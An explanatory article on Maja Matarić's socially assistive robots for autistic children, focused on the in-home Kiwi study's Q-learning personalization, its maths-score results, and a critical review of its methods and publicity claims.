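# Maja Matarić's socially assistive robots for children with autism

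## From the first laboratory studies to the home, 2005 to 2017

Maja Matarić, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), works on socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction, such as coaching or encouragement, rather than physical work. She trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent the 1990s working on teams of cooperating robots, and turned to assistive machines after 2000. According to the USC Robotics and Autonomous Systems Center's page *Maja J. Matarić*, the people her research group, the Interaction Lab, hopes to help include children with autism, stroke survivors, and people with depression, anxiety or Alzheimer's disease.

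The lab's best-known autism study put a table-top robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 children aged 3 to 7, for about a month each, to play maths games with them. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) wanted to support social and cognitive learning together, but the main learning result they report is in maths. The lab's earlier autism experiments had instead measured how much children talked, copied and joined in.

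### What counts as a socially assistive robot

In the early 2000s "assistive robot" usually meant a machine that touched people or moved things for them, such as a robotic wheelchair or an arm that exercises a patient's limb. Other researchers built sociable robots, which engaged people for the sake of the interaction itself. In their 2005 paper *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*, Feil-Seifer and Matarić defined a new field as the overlap of the two. A socially assistive robot has to hold a person's attention, as a sociable robot does, but its purpose is to help the person make measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning.

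Their example was stroke. In one effective form of therapy, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened arm but never moves it for them. A robot that doesn't touch the patient could do some of that coaching, and it would be much safer to test than one that moves the patient's limbs.

In their 2005 paper, Feil-Seifer and Matarić wrote that a socially assistive robot should ideally need no expert operator, and that the people who already provide the care should be able to start, stop and configure it themselves. Their reason for using a robot in tasks without physical contact, where a computer might do, was that people readily see goals and intentions in even very simple moving machines. They conceded that it was still an open question how this tendency leads to better results in therapy or learning.

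### Autism and the case for a robot

Autism spectrum disorder (autism) is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour. It varies greatly between children, so one may talk fluently but struggle to take turns, while another hardly speaks. Autism can also involve strengths, and *Differences in Spontaneous Interactions of Autistic Children* mentions visuo-spatial skill, memory and musical ability among them. *Say ‘Hi’ to Kiwi*, a magazine article from USC's Viterbi School of Engineering, repeats a saying among autistic people and their families that if you have met one person with autism, you have met exactly one. This variation is a practical problem for robot designers. Many children with autism find eye contact hard, so a program that treats an averted gaze as boredom will misjudge a child who is following a game closely.

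Joint attention, a frequent goal of autism therapy, means sharing attention to an object or event with another person. For example, a parent points at an aeroplane, and the child looks at it and then back at the parent. Much early social learning depends on exchanges like this, and therapists practise them with children who do not pick them up on their own.

That practice takes many hours with a trained adult. Pakkar, Clabaugh and colleagues (2020) write in *Designing a Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term In-Home Use for Children* that the fees, the travel and the time parents or carers must give up prevent many families from getting early therapy.

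The lab had several reasons for thinking a robot could help. Gisele Ragusa, the education researcher who worked with Matarić on the home study, told USC Viterbi that conversation can overwhelm a child with autism because tone of voice, gesture and facial expression all arrive at once. A robot is more predictable and can give the same concrete signal every time, such as a green light for a correct answer. Pakkar and colleagues write that a robot's physical presence makes people more likely to follow instructions, engage and learn, though the findings they cite concern human–robot interaction in general, not autism. A robot can also stay in the house between therapy sessions.

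Matarić's group has consistently presented the robot as an addition to therapists. Matarić spoke of technology that can "complement human care" in the university's press release *Socially-assistive robots help kids with autism learn by providing personalized prompts* (2014), and USC Viterbi reports the same position for Kiwi. The line between adding to therapists and replacing them is somewhat less clear in *Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2011), which describes the field's aim as automating the supervision, coaching, motivation and companionship in one-on-one care where there are gaps. For a family with no therapist, a robot that did this would come close to being a substitute.

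### What a responsive robot changed

By the late 2000s, several research groups had reported that children with autism, including some who otherwise kept to themselves, would approach and play with robots. Nobody had checked whether the robots' behaviour contributed to this or whether any interesting toy would have had the same effect.

Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2009), in *Toward Socially Assistive Robotics for Augmenting Interventions for Children with Autism*, tested this with a mobile robot that carried a bubble blower and two large coloured buttons. They chose bubbles because clinicians already use them in diagnosing autism, since a child tends to interact with whoever is blowing them. In one condition, pushing either button made the robot turn on the spot and blow bubbles, and otherwise it did nothing. In the other, the robot did the same things at random intervals and the buttons had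 no effect. Observers counted each child's speech, gestures, movements and button pushes from video.

The pilot began with four children aged from 20 months to 12 years, three of them with autism. An equipment fault reduced the group to three, two of them with autism. With the responsive robot, total speech rose from 39.4 utterances to 48.4, and button pushes rose from 14.7 to 21.9. Speech to the parent nearly doubled, from 17.8 utterances to 33, while speech to the robot barely changed, from 6.2 to 6.6. The increase in speech to the parent is encouraging because the robot was meant to get people talking to each other.

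Three children are too few to establish this. Feil-Seifer and Matarić calculated that a proper test would need between 31 and 67. The comparison was also between a machine that responds to the child and one that does not. A bubble machine with a working button responds too, so even with more children, the comparison would not show whether the machine has to be a robot.

In *Distance-Based Computational Models for Facilitating Robot Interaction with Children*, published in 2012, Feil-Seifer and Matarić described an experiment in which eight children with autism from five families played in a room with a parent and a humanoid robot on a mobile base. When a child stood more than a metre away, the robot waved, then approached after ten seconds. It made an approving sound when the child came closer and a disappointed one when the child moved away. It did nothing if the child stepped behind it,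 so the child always had somewhere to hide.

Four children liked the robot. The other four kept to the walls or stayed close to their parent, and all four asked to stop early. The strongest reactions included screaming at the robot and running away. The main complaint was a high-pitched noise from the motors, and some children also disliked the loud, sudden arm movements. The lab changed both, and built a plainer robot without the humanoid torso for children who found the first one intimidating.

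If half the children may react like this, the robot needs a way to detect it. Feil-Seifer and Matarić found that a child's position in the room was a good clue. Children who liked the robot spent more than 80% of the session interacting with it or its bubbles, and the others spent less than 20%. So they built a statistical model from eight quantities that an overhead camera could measure: the child's distance from the robot, the parent and the nearest wall, the angle between child and robot, and four measures of how fast the child's position and angle were changing. The model learned from examples labelled by people the typical range of these numbers for each of four states: interacting, avoiding the robot, staying near the parent and standing against the wall. It then assigned each two-second stretch of play to the most likely state. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, and the three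 human coders agreed with one another 92% of the time.

The 94% figure overstates the model's ability because most stretches showed interaction, which the model recognized 99% of the time. It recognized only 62% of avoidance and labelled nearly all the rest as interaction, the worst mistake a robot can make when it is frightening a child. The training and test stretches also came from the same recorded sessions, so the figure does not show how well the model would work with a child who was not in its data. Feil-Seifer and Matarić made no therapeutic claims for it.

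In *Understanding Interaction Dynamics in Socially Assistive Robotics with Children with ASD*, Short and Mataric (2015) reexamined data from the 2012 experiment to explore why the children had reacted so differently. They found that bubbles seemed to draw in the children who spoke least and distract those who spoke most. They suggested that some children treated the robot as an agent, acting for itself like a person or an animal, while others treated it as an interesting object.

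Short, Deng and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agency in Interactions Between Children With Autism and Socially Assistive Robots*, explored the idea with six children and four machines: a responsive humanoid, a box-shaped robot with similar behaviour, a humanoid that behaved at random, and a robotic toy that blew bubbles. One group of children made the most sounds with the toy and responded much the same to each of the other robots. The other group vocalized most with the humanoids, and looked less at the humanoid part when the robot acted at random. Because Short and colleagues formed these groups from the reactions of only six children, the split is better treated as a hypothesis than as a typology. If it holds, a single design is unlikely to suit every child, since a feature that engages one may hinder another.

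### Help that grows only as needed

Alongside the play studies, the lab tried to teach imitation, a social skill that many children with autism are late to develop. Jillian Greczek, the doctoral student who ran the main experiment, gave the example of a child at break time who watches a playground game, sees how it works and joins in.

The teaching method, graded cueing, came from occupational therapy. The therapist gives the least help that might be enough and becomes more specific only if the person still struggles. Learners get frustrated when they have too little help, but too much is patronizing and leaves them with nothing to work out.

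The first trial had only two children, who copied a robot's arm poses (Feil-Seifer and Mataric, 2012, *A Simon-Says Robot Providing Autonomous Imitation Feedback Using Graded Cueing*). One child corrected every mistake, whether the robot gave graded cues or merely said that the pose was wrong. The other corrected 9 of 17 mistakes with graded cues and none of 6 without them. The cues seem to have helped that child a good deal, but the robot always used them in the first session and dropped them in the second, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the difference.

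In *A Computational Model of Graded Cueing* (2013), Greczek, Atrash and Matarić turned the technique into a procedure with four levels of help, worded by an autism therapist. At the first level, the robot might only ask "Are you sure?" after a wrong pose. At the second, it told the child to look again at one arm, and moved its own arm. At the third, it said what to do, for instance to bend the right arm. At the fourth, it imitated the child's mistaken pose so that the child could see the difference. The program estimated each child's ability, updated the estimate after every response, and used it to choose the first prompt in each round. The robot then moved up one level at a time. Kiwi later gave help with maths in similar steps.

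For the full test, reported in *Graded cueing feedback in robot-mediated imitation practice for children with autism* (2014), Greczek, Kaszubski and colleagues worked with 12 children aged 7 to 10. Each child played a copycat game with Nao, a small commercial humanoid, five times over two and a half weeks. Greczek and Matarić give the details in *Toward Encouraging User Autonomy in Socially Assistive Human-Robot Interaction*. Six children received graded cues, and the other six received the most specific prompt after every mistake. A depth camera measured how closely each child's arms matched the robot's.

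Children in the graded group held steady or improved slightly, while those in the comparison group held steady or declined slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers counted two incidents of frustration with graded cues and four without. The comparison group got the fullest help available every time, although the university's press release described a control robot that simply repeated its command, which makes it sound as if more help worked better than less. The experiment suggests that holding some help back did these children no visible harm, which matters if the aim is for them to manage without the robot.

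### Working without an operator

Much research on robots that interact with people relies on Wizard of Oz control, in which a hidden person chooses some or all of the robot's actions. This lets researchers study a child's reactions before anyone has written software good enough to control the robot by itself. An autonomous robot, by contrast, runs without a hidden operator.

In the 2012 play sessions, software handled the robot's movements, but a person had to tell it when the child made a sound. No available program could distinguish speech to the robot from speech to the parent, echolalia (repeating phrases heard elsewhere) or sounds a child makes for the sensation. The researchers therefore treated every sound as social, accepting that the robot would sometimes reward sounds that were not. In the Simon-Says trial, the robot judged poses by itself with 96% accuracy, but it only had to recognize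 a set of arm gestures from a single seated child.

Clabaugh and colleagues consider a hidden operator infeasible for home use, given how much children's needs vary, how unpredictable homes are and how many children need support. But the lab was still far from being able to do without one. In 2009 Feil-Seifer and Matarić listed four abilities that a therapy robot needs: to sense what the child is doing and roughly what it means, to act autonomously, to respond to the way an interaction develops over time, and to evaluate how well the interaction is going. By their own account, the robot in the bubble experiment had only the first two, and its sensing was limited to button pushes.

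The experiments were also short. Even the copycat study, spread over two and a half weeks, gave each child only about 50 minutes with the robot, too little time for the novelty to wear off. These experiments could not show whether a child at home would still want to play in the fourth week, with siblings interrupting and no engineer there when the software froze. Nearly all research on socially assistive robots for autism had stayed short and tightly controlled, which Pakkar and colleagues blame on the high cost of long studies in real settings.

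The US National Science Foundation funded a longer project. In April 2012 it made four awards of $10 million each, spread over five years (Boucher, 2012, *NSF Announces New Expeditions in Computing Awards*). One went to a project on socially assistive robots for young children, directed by Brian Scassellati of Yale. Matarić was a co-principal investigator, and the other partners were Stanford and MIT. According to the Daily Trojan's *Viterbi receives $10-million grant to develop robots* (2012), the robots were to supplement caregivers and teachers and form long-term relationships with children. MIT Media Lab's *Socially Assistive Robotics* gives the goal as social, emotional and cognitive growth, which was broader than the focus on speech and imitation in Matarić's earlier autism work and could include maths. Scassellati's group published its own month-long home study in 2018. USC's robot,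 Kiwi, had already left the laboratory by the spring of 2017, when it was playing a space-themed maths game with a young boy in a family home in South Los Angeles.

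## How Kiwi worked and adapted to each child, 2017 to 2019

Kiwi was a SPRITE robot dressed as a green, bird-like character. The Interaction Lab had designed SPRITE for research with many kinds of people. *SPRITE* (Short, Short and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that researchers can dress to suit its users. The robot could also wear a dragon costume or a toddler's hooded sweatshirt.

### The machine

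SPRITE is about 30 cm tall and has no arms, because it doesn't need to handle objects. Six motors in the base move rods that hold up a flat plate. The plate can slide sideways, forwards and backwards, or up and down, and it can also turn and tilt forwards or sideways. It slides only about 5 cm and tilts up to about 45 degrees, but this is enough for the robot to nod, lean, dance a little or turn towards a screen. USC Viterbi gives Kiwi's height as two feet, twice the figure in the technical papers, perhaps because it included the box under the robot that held its computer, speakers and power supply.

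A small display inside the costume showed two eyes, eyebrows and a mouth. The lab's software matched the mouth to the robot's speech and timed the body movements to fit. It could also play speech prepared in advance, so the robot didn't need an internet connection. A touchscreen with a camera on top stood in front of Kiwi for the games. Families only had to provide a power socket and enough space.

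SPRITE's mechanical parts cost less than $1,500, which Short and colleagues considered cheap enough to put copies in several homes. Gisele Ragusa said in the Daily Trojan's *Researchers develop personalized learning robots for children with autism* that the team wanted a quiet robot that was warm and fuzzy but durable. Motor noise had been the main complaint about the lab's humanoid in the 2012 play sessions. The team also kept Kiwi's emotional displays simple, because sensory input often overwhelms children with autism, and let each child decide the character's gender.

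### A session with Kiwi

The family could switch the robot on whenever they liked. Kiwi introduced itself as a space explorer trying to return to its home planet, and behaved more like a companion than a teacher. At the start of a session it said it needed the child's help to reach a particular planet, and that they would get there by finishing the day's games. The child then played on the touchscreen while Kiwi talked, moved and gave hints. At the end Kiwi congratulated the child on reaching the planet and asked open-ended questions about the child's day. The researchers encouraged families to hold five sessions a week and to play every game at least once per session, but required neither.

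Clabaugh and colleagues count ten types of game but describe only nine. In Pack Moon-Rocks, the child dragged between one and ten rocks into a box. In other games, the child chose the galaxy with more stars, found the planet with a particular number, shared stars equally between two alien pets, put numbered pets in order, sorted objects or completed patterns. Early childhood educators commented on a first version, and the team tried a second in a preschool classroom before adapting the games for children with autism. The team also aligned the games with the school achievement test it used to measure progress.

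In Identify Alien Emotion, the explicitly social game, the child looked at the faces of one or more aliens and worked out what they were feeling. USC Viterbi reports that Kiwi also taught joint attention, but none of the nine games had the child practise it directly. A child may have practised it by looking back and forth between the screen and the robot, or by playing with a parent, but the software did not track this or adapt to it.

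Kiwi gave a spoken hint after a mistake, and the feedback level determined how much the hint revealed. For example, a child might put only three energy crystals in a box that needed five. At level 1, Kiwi repeated that the box needed five. At level 2, it suggested counting aloud while dragging the crystals one by one. At level 3, it said there were too few and told the child to add more. At level 4, it gave the answer, saying that the box had three crystals and needed two more. At level 5, it suggested trying something else, and the session moved on. These steps resemble the graded cueing in the lab's imitation studies.

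### Five controllers

Clabaugh and colleagues sorted what the robot said into five kinds of act, an idea they took from the philosophy of language, in which promising and asking are things people do by speaking. A separate piece of software, called a controller, handled each kind:

- The disclosure controller told the child something about the robot, such as that it needed help.
- The promise controller committed the robot to something later, such as reaching the planet.
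- The instruction controller set the child a game at some level of challenge.
- The feedback controller chose how much help to give.
- The inquiry controller asked the child questions.

A meta-controller above them switched on one controller at a time. In Kiwi's sessions it ran them in order, from the opening disclosure to the closing questions. The scheme could in principle cover other robots and subjects. In this study, only the instruction and feedback controllers learned from the child. The disclosures, promises and questions were meant to build a relationship and keep the child interested.

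Dividing the work this way made the learning problem smaller. A single program that learned the best combination of challenge and help for each game would have had 200 combinations to compare, while the two separate programs had 50 and 40 options. The disadvantage is that each program's choices affected the other's results, and both kept changing their behaviour as they learned. A good hint can save a child from further mistakes and make a hard level look suitable, while a level that is too hard can make a good hint look useless.

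### How Q-learning works

Both controllers used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and uses it to choose better actions later. In many other kinds of machine learning, a program studies examples that come with the right answers. Reinforcement learning suited Kiwi because nobody knew beforehand which level would be right for each child in each game.

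The program used a list of situations it could face, called states, and a list of things it could do, called actions. For the level of challenge, the state was the game and the action was the level. Ten games with five levels each made 50 pairs, and for each pair the program stored a number, Q, that estimated how much reward the level would bring in that game.

After each action, the program corrects the number for the pair it has just tried. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard rule, which in words is:

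*new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value in the next state − old value)*

The part in brackets is the gap between what happened and what the program had predicted. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The discount, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Later rewards probably mattered little for Kiwi's choice of level, because the software picked the next game at random regardless of the level it had just used. In practice, the program had ten small problems to solve, one for each game.

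Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, later rewards are ignored, and the estimate for level 4 of Pack Moon-Rocks starts at 0. If the child does well and the reward is 4, the estimate rises halfway to 4, from 0 to 2. If the next attempt goes badly and the reward is −4, the estimate drops halfway to −4, from 2 to −1. If level 3 of the same game has an estimate of 1.5, it now looks like the better choice.

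A program that always chose the highest number could miss a better level that it had never tried. A common solution is to choose the best action found so far most of the time and a random one otherwise. But in a game for children, some of the random choices will be too hard or too easy.

Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the true values if it keeps trying every pair indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks in the right way. A month in a family's home is much too short for that guarantee. The proof also holds only if the same action keeps the same average result, but a child who is learning to count will find level 3 easier in the fourth week than in the first.

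### Choosing the level of challenge

The reward for challenge was the game's level, *c*, if the child made no more than five mistakes, and −*c* if the child made more. A game at level 4 earned +4 with two mistakes and −4 with six. The reward was meant to find the hardest level the child could manage, following advice from research on learning to give learners enough new material to stretch them but no more than they can take in.

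The limit of five mistakes came from an earlier study in which 31 typically developing preschool children each had one session with a robot tutor. Clabaugh and colleagues also used data from those children to make starting predictions about the children in the home study. These predictions may be inaccurate for a child with autism whose maths is well behind or ahead of their other skills.

The formula ignores some differences that a teacher would notice. A perfect game and a game with five mistakes earn the same reward. If a child stays within the limit in a proportion *p* of games at level *c*, the average reward is *c* × (2*p* − 1). A child who always manages level 3 therefore earns an average of 3, and so does a child who manages level 5 in four games out of five. The formula scores these two results equally, even though the second child fails one game in five.

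For a child who fails at every level, the formula still favors lower levels, because the penalty for failing is 1 at level 1 and rises to 5 at level 5. The rewards would stay low however well the program adapted, so Clabaugh and colleagues warn against reading a low reward as a failure to adapt.

### Choosing the level of feedback

The feedback program chose among the first four levels of help, which with ten games makes 40 values. It did not need to learn when to use level 5, because that followed automatically once a child went over the limit of five mistakes. The reward was:

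*−f / (m + h + 1), plus 5 if the child made no more than five mistakes*

Here *f* is the level of feedback, *m* the number of mistakes and *h* the number of times the child asked for help. With *f* = 3, one mistake and one request, the penalty is 3/3 = 1 and the reward is 5 − 1 = 4.

The penalty encourages the robot to give little help, but it shrinks as the child makes more mistakes or asks for help more often:

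| Mistakes and requests | Reward at feedback level 1 | Reward at feedback level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mistake, no requests | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 mistakes, no requests | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| 5 mistakes, 2 requests | 4.88 | 4.50 |
| 6 mistakes, no requests | −0.14 | −0.57 |

The robot lost few points for giving away the answer once a child had struggled for a while. After one mistake, it lost 1.5 more points for the fullest hint than for the slightest one. After five mistakes and two requests for help, the difference was less than 0.4. Requests never counted towards the limit of five mistakes, so a child could ask for help freely.

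The same division also makes the reward at any given level of help go up with each mistake until the sixth. A level 4 hint earns 3 points with one mistake and 4 points with three, although most teachers would prefer one mistake to three. The bonus of 5 counteracts this, because the robot loses it as soon as the child goes over the limit.

Neither formula includes attention, speech or social behaviour, so Kiwi's personalization depended on mistakes and requests for help in the games, nearly all of which were maths games. *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions* (Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program adjusted challenge and feedback during the sessions, while the researchers modelled engagement afterwards from recordings. USC Viterbi describes Kiwi tracking a boy's gaze as he played, which could give the mistaken impression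 that the robot adapted to where he looked.

### How quickly it adapted

The level of challenge began to settle only after more than 100 games. Children played an average of 13.27 games per session, so Clabaugh and colleagues estimate that this took ten sessions, or about 132 games. They consider that reasonable because the children completed an average of 14.1 sessions. Even so, a typical child had finished about 70% of their sessions by then.

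The true share may be smaller, because the paper's averages are inconsistent. Clabaugh and colleagues also report a mean of 302.5 games per child, which would take nearly 23 sessions at 13.27 games per session. If that mean is correct, 132 games is about 44% of a typical child's play. They write that the average number of sessions rises from 14.1 to 17.57 when the two children who played least are excluded. This is impossible, because the remaining children would have completed more sessions than the whole group.

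The slow pace is not surprising, since 100 games allow an average of only two tries for each of the 50 values. Because the table stores each value separately, a child's failure at level 3 of one game also doesn't change the values for level 4 of that game or level 3 of any other.

Feedback settled faster, after 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help, and the average child made 113.4 of these. But 25 to 50 events spread over 40 values is only about one try per value, hardly enough to find the best level of help for every game. Almost any hint earns 3 to 5 points if the child stays within the limit, so the average reward could level off before the program had learned much. Clabaugh and colleagues also report feedback rewards between 0 and 1, a range that their formula does not produce. They may have rescaled the numbers.

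The researchers' main evidence of adaptation is that each child's average reward levelled off. An average tends to do this anyway, because each new game changes it less than the one before. They also point out that the average reward for challenge matched the children's maths scores before the study. That would probably happen even if the robot chose levels at random, since children who are better at maths make fewer mistakes at any level.

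The study did not compare Kiwi with a robot that chose at random or kept to one level, which would have helped to settle the question. Clabaugh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Castellano and colleagues in which a program trained on a 15-minute interaction adapted no better than a random one. Kiwi had far more time to learn, so it may well have done better.

### What the delay meant for individual children

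The adaptation results cover 15 of the 17 children, because the first two had the system before it was finished and there are no personalization data for them. Two others, labelled P3 and P8, played too few games for the level of challenge to settle. P6 and P11 played many more, 715 and 520 respectively, and the program had time to adapt smoothly to both.

The paper gives two incompatible totals for the number of games P16 played. One passage lists the child among those who played the most, with 592 games. Another gives the total as 129 and uses P16 to show what happens when a child plays too little. The published journal version has the same conflict. The 592 games probably belong to P15, whom Clabaugh and colleagues mention elsewhere, alongside P6 and P11, as having played for a long period. They also write both that the program settled on the lowest level of challenge for P16 and that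 it failed to adapt to P16. If 129 is the right total, the program had barely reached the point where the level began to settle for other children.

For P17, by contrast, even level 5 was too easy. This child was one of the oldest and the strongest at maths. The program had no harder level, so learning more about the child could not help. P17 also gave the robot the lowest score for adaptability. But these ratings are a weak guide to the software, because P7 and P1, one of the two children without personalization data, gave adaptability scores only one point apart on a seven-point scale.

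The delay was probably hardest on children who needed easy games. If a program started with no information and tried all five levels once in each of the ten games, a child who could manage only level 1 would fail 40 games and make at least 240 mistakes. Kiwi's starting predictions may have prevented some of these failures, but the same kind of problem remained. Clabaugh and colleagues suggest that children who ended up at lower levels were less engaged because they had met too many hard games before the program adjusted.

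A simpler method might have spared children some of those games. In its own month-long home study, Scassellati's group adjusted the difficulty based on the child's past performance and fixed thresholds. Such a rule can start every game at level 1 and move up only when the child succeeds, so a child who struggles at level 2 would not have to play at level 5.

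## What the children learned, and what the study could not show

The children's maths scores rose even though Kiwi's software was slow to settle on a level of challenge. Clabaugh and colleagues credit the robot's personalization, but their study had no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of personalization, or even of the robot, from everything else that happened to the children in those weeks.

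### The children and the test

Gisele Ragusa led recruitment through California's regional centers for developmental services and local school districts. Staff there received flyers, and interested families contacted the team. The 17 children, 15 boys and 2 girls, had mild to moderate autism and intelligence scores above 70, so the study did not test Kiwi with children who have more severe autism or an intellectual disability. The group included three pairs of siblings, whose results are not fully independent because they share parents and a home.

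Each robot stayed for at least 30 days, and for 41 on average. Clabaugh and colleagues write that they left each robot in place until the child had completed at least 20 sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 14.1 sessions they report elsewhere.

The team measured learning with two parts of the WIAT-II, a standardized school achievement test. For young children, the numerical operations part covers early calculation and telling numbers apart. The math reasoning part covers quantity, order, patterns and simple word problems. The team preferred this edition to the newer WIAT-III, whose timed math fluency test might put children with autism at a disadvantage.

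The WIAT-II converts a child's answers into a standard score, which compares the child with others of the same age. The average is 100, and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. A child who learns at the usual rate keeps roughly the same score, so growing six weeks older should not raise it. This makes the test a better measure than a count of correct answers. But Clabaugh and colleagues describe it as a test for people aged 4 to 85, and at least two of the children were under 4.

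### How much the scores rose

Sixteen of the 17 children took the test at both the start and the end. P3 missed the second test for personal reasons. All 16 improved, with statistically significant average gains of 7.0 points in numerical operations and 7.125 in math reasoning. If each child's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all 16 would rise in only about one in 65,000 studies, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

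Clabaugh and colleagues also give effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.53 for numerical operations and 0.54 for math reasoning, which researchers usually call medium. Cohen's *d* is the average gain divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. For numerical operations, the average gain of 7.0 points implies a standard deviation of about 13 points. A child who began in the middle of the group and made the average gain would end up ahead of about 70% of the group's starting scores.

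The change is also noticeable by national standards. A child whose score rises from 80 to 87 moves from about the 9th percentile to the 19th. But an effect size calculated this way measures how much the children changed, whatever the cause, so it would be the same if a new teacher had produced the whole gain.

The children's gains varied widely around the averages. P16, one of the youngest children, rose from 69 to 84 in numerical operations and from 68 to 80 in math reasoning. P17, one of the oldest, made only small gains and had already found the hardest games too easy. Clabaugh and colleagues suggest that the younger children had more room to improve.

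Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean. A very low score often reflects a bad day as well as low ability, so the next score tends to be higher even if the child has learned nothing. P8 does not fit this explanation. This child started at 56 in numerical operations and 48 in math reasoning but gained less than average. P8 also played the fewest games, so may have gained less because of too little practice.

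### Other explanations for the gains

All the children were in full-time education and therapy during the study. The services varied with each child's needs, and some may well have included number work. Intensive support of this kind might raise an age-adjusted score, even though ordinary schooling would not necessarily do so.

The children may also have found the second test easier because they had taken the first about six weeks before. They had also had time to get used to Ragusa, who gave both tests and conducted the family interviews. She told the Daily Trojan that she was "involved with every single family, start to finish." A four-year-old with autism may say much more to someone familiar than to a stranger.

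Ragusa also knew that every child had spent the month with the robot. Testing young children involves small judgements, such as how long to wait for an answer, and hoping for improvement can bias these without the examiner intending it. An outside examiner who didn't know which children had used Kiwi would have removed this doubt, but the study would have needed some children who hadn't used it.

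Another problem is that the team had aligned Kiwi's games with the WIAT-II. Children who spend weeks finding numbers and completing patterns on a screen should get better at test questions about numbers and patterns. This learning is real but may be narrower than general progress in maths.

The evidence for personalization is weaker still. The two children without personalization data improved too. P16 was among the five children with the largest gains, although Clabaugh and colleagues write that the system had failed to adapt to this child. They state that all the children made gains whether or not the software found the right level.

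The study's best evidence that the robot contributed is that children who played at least the average number of games made strong gains, as one would expect if the games taught them something. However, the researchers did not assign how much each child played, and those who chose to play more may have been readier to learn. Even a clear link between playing and learning would not show whether Kiwi added anything to the games, because no group played them on a tablet without the robot.

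Two of the authors had ties to Embodied, Inc., a company that developed a companion robot for children. According to the paper's disclosure, Matarić had co-founded it but was no longer involved. Caitlyn Clabaugh, the first author, was a full-time employee but had not been involved with the company while she did the research. The other authors, including Ragusa, declared no commercial or financial conflicts. These ties are another reason to want an independent test, though they are not evidence that anything was wrong with the results.

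### Can each child be their own control?

Clabaugh and colleagues defend the lack of a control group by arguing that people with autism vary too widely in their symptoms and severity. They write that autism research typically uses a single-case model instead, which compares each child's results before and after treatment.

With eight children in each group, one group could easily include more children who speak fluently or count well, and the results might differ for that reason alone. Comparing children with themselves accounts for differences that stay the same throughout the study, but not for things that change during it, such as other teaching or growing familiarity with the test. Random assignment accounts for both on average, but it needs more children when they vary more.

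A full single-case design also requires more than one test before the treatment and one after. Researchers measure the child several times beforehand, to see whether the score is already rising, and keep measuring once the treatment begins. To check whether the improvement follows the treatment, they may withdraw the treatment and see whether the improvement fades, or start it at different times with different children and see whether each child improves only after starting.

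For measuring progress in maths, staggered starts would have suited Kiwi better than withdrawing the robot, because a child who has learned to count will not forget how when it leaves. The lab installed its robots over a long period, with some deployments as late as 2019, so it could perhaps have tested the later children several times while they waited. Kiwi recorded every answer in the games, but only after it arrived, and a single earlier score cannot show whether a child was already catching up.

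### The claims about social skills and lasting gains

The university made broader claims than the paper did. Dawson (2020), in *Socially Assistive Robot Helps Children with Autism Learn*, reported that all the children had improved in maths and 92% in social skills, citing Ragusa. USC Viterbi's magazine article repeats the 92% figure but later states that all the children improved in both areas. It also describes a third round of testing, 30 days after the study ended, which found that the children had kept their gains. Dawson mentions assessments only before and after the robot's stay.

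Clabaugh and colleagues report no social outcome and describe no test of social skills in their methods section. Their abstract mentions "long-term retention of intervention content", but they describe only two tests, one at the start and one at the end. An earlier two-page conference paper by Clabaugh, Becerra and colleagues, *Month-long, In-home Case Study of a Socially Assistive Robot for Children*, appeared in March 2018, while the deployments were still going on, so it could not have included final results for the whole group.

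The 92% is also a strange number for a study of this size. Fifteen children out of 16, or 16 out of 17, rounds to 94%. In a group of 17 or fewer, only 11 out of 12 or 12 out of 13 rounds to 92%, so Ragusa may have had social results for only some of the children. Neither university article names the test or gives any scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvements were.

There is some informal evidence that the children got on better with other people. Ragusa told USC Viterbi that they did, and that their relationship with Kiwi "snowballed into a social relationship with the family". Parents told the team much the same, according to the Daily Trojan. This is plausible, since relatives often sat with the child during the games. But these parents had volunteered for the study and knew what it was for. Some of the other examples, such as children saying hello to Kiwi after school, are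 of behaviour towards the robot, which may not carry over to people.

### What Yale found when it measured a social skill

Scassellati's group at Yale had already measured a social skill away from the robot. Their study, *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018), involved 12 children aged 6 to 12. Each child was to spend half an hour a day for about a month playing with a parent or other caregiver and a small table-top robot, an early prototype of the commercial robot Jibo.

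Most of these games were explicitly social. In one, the child designed a rocket while the caregiver looked away, then had to explain how to build the same one. The robot also encouraged joint attention by looking at the child, then the screen, then the caregiver, so that the child might follow its gaze. USC Viterbi reports that Kiwi taught joint attention too, but the games that Clabaugh and colleagues describe include no such exercise.

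To test joint attention, a researcher played with the child without the robot and worked six prompts into the play, such as calling the child's name or looking at something to see whether the child looked too. The researchers did this four times. Nine children had usable results:

| When the children were tested | Average joint attention score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.89 |
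| First day with the robot | 15.67 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.89 |
| 30 days after the robot left | 18.22 |

The children took the test twice in the month before the robot arrived. Their average score fell slightly over that month, even though they had the same therapies and schooling and had already taken the test once. It then rose by 5.2 points in the month with the robot. Practice and outside therapy are therefore less likely explanations than they are for Kiwi's maths results. However, the children took only one test at each point, far fewer than the repeated measurements in a full single-case design.

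A month after the robot was removed, about half the improvement had disappeared, and what remained was no longer statistically significant. With only nine children, a real lasting benefit of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Scassellati and colleagues warn that the gains may fade without continued support. Their result makes it harder to accept, without further evidence, the claim that the children who used Kiwi kept all their social gains for a month.

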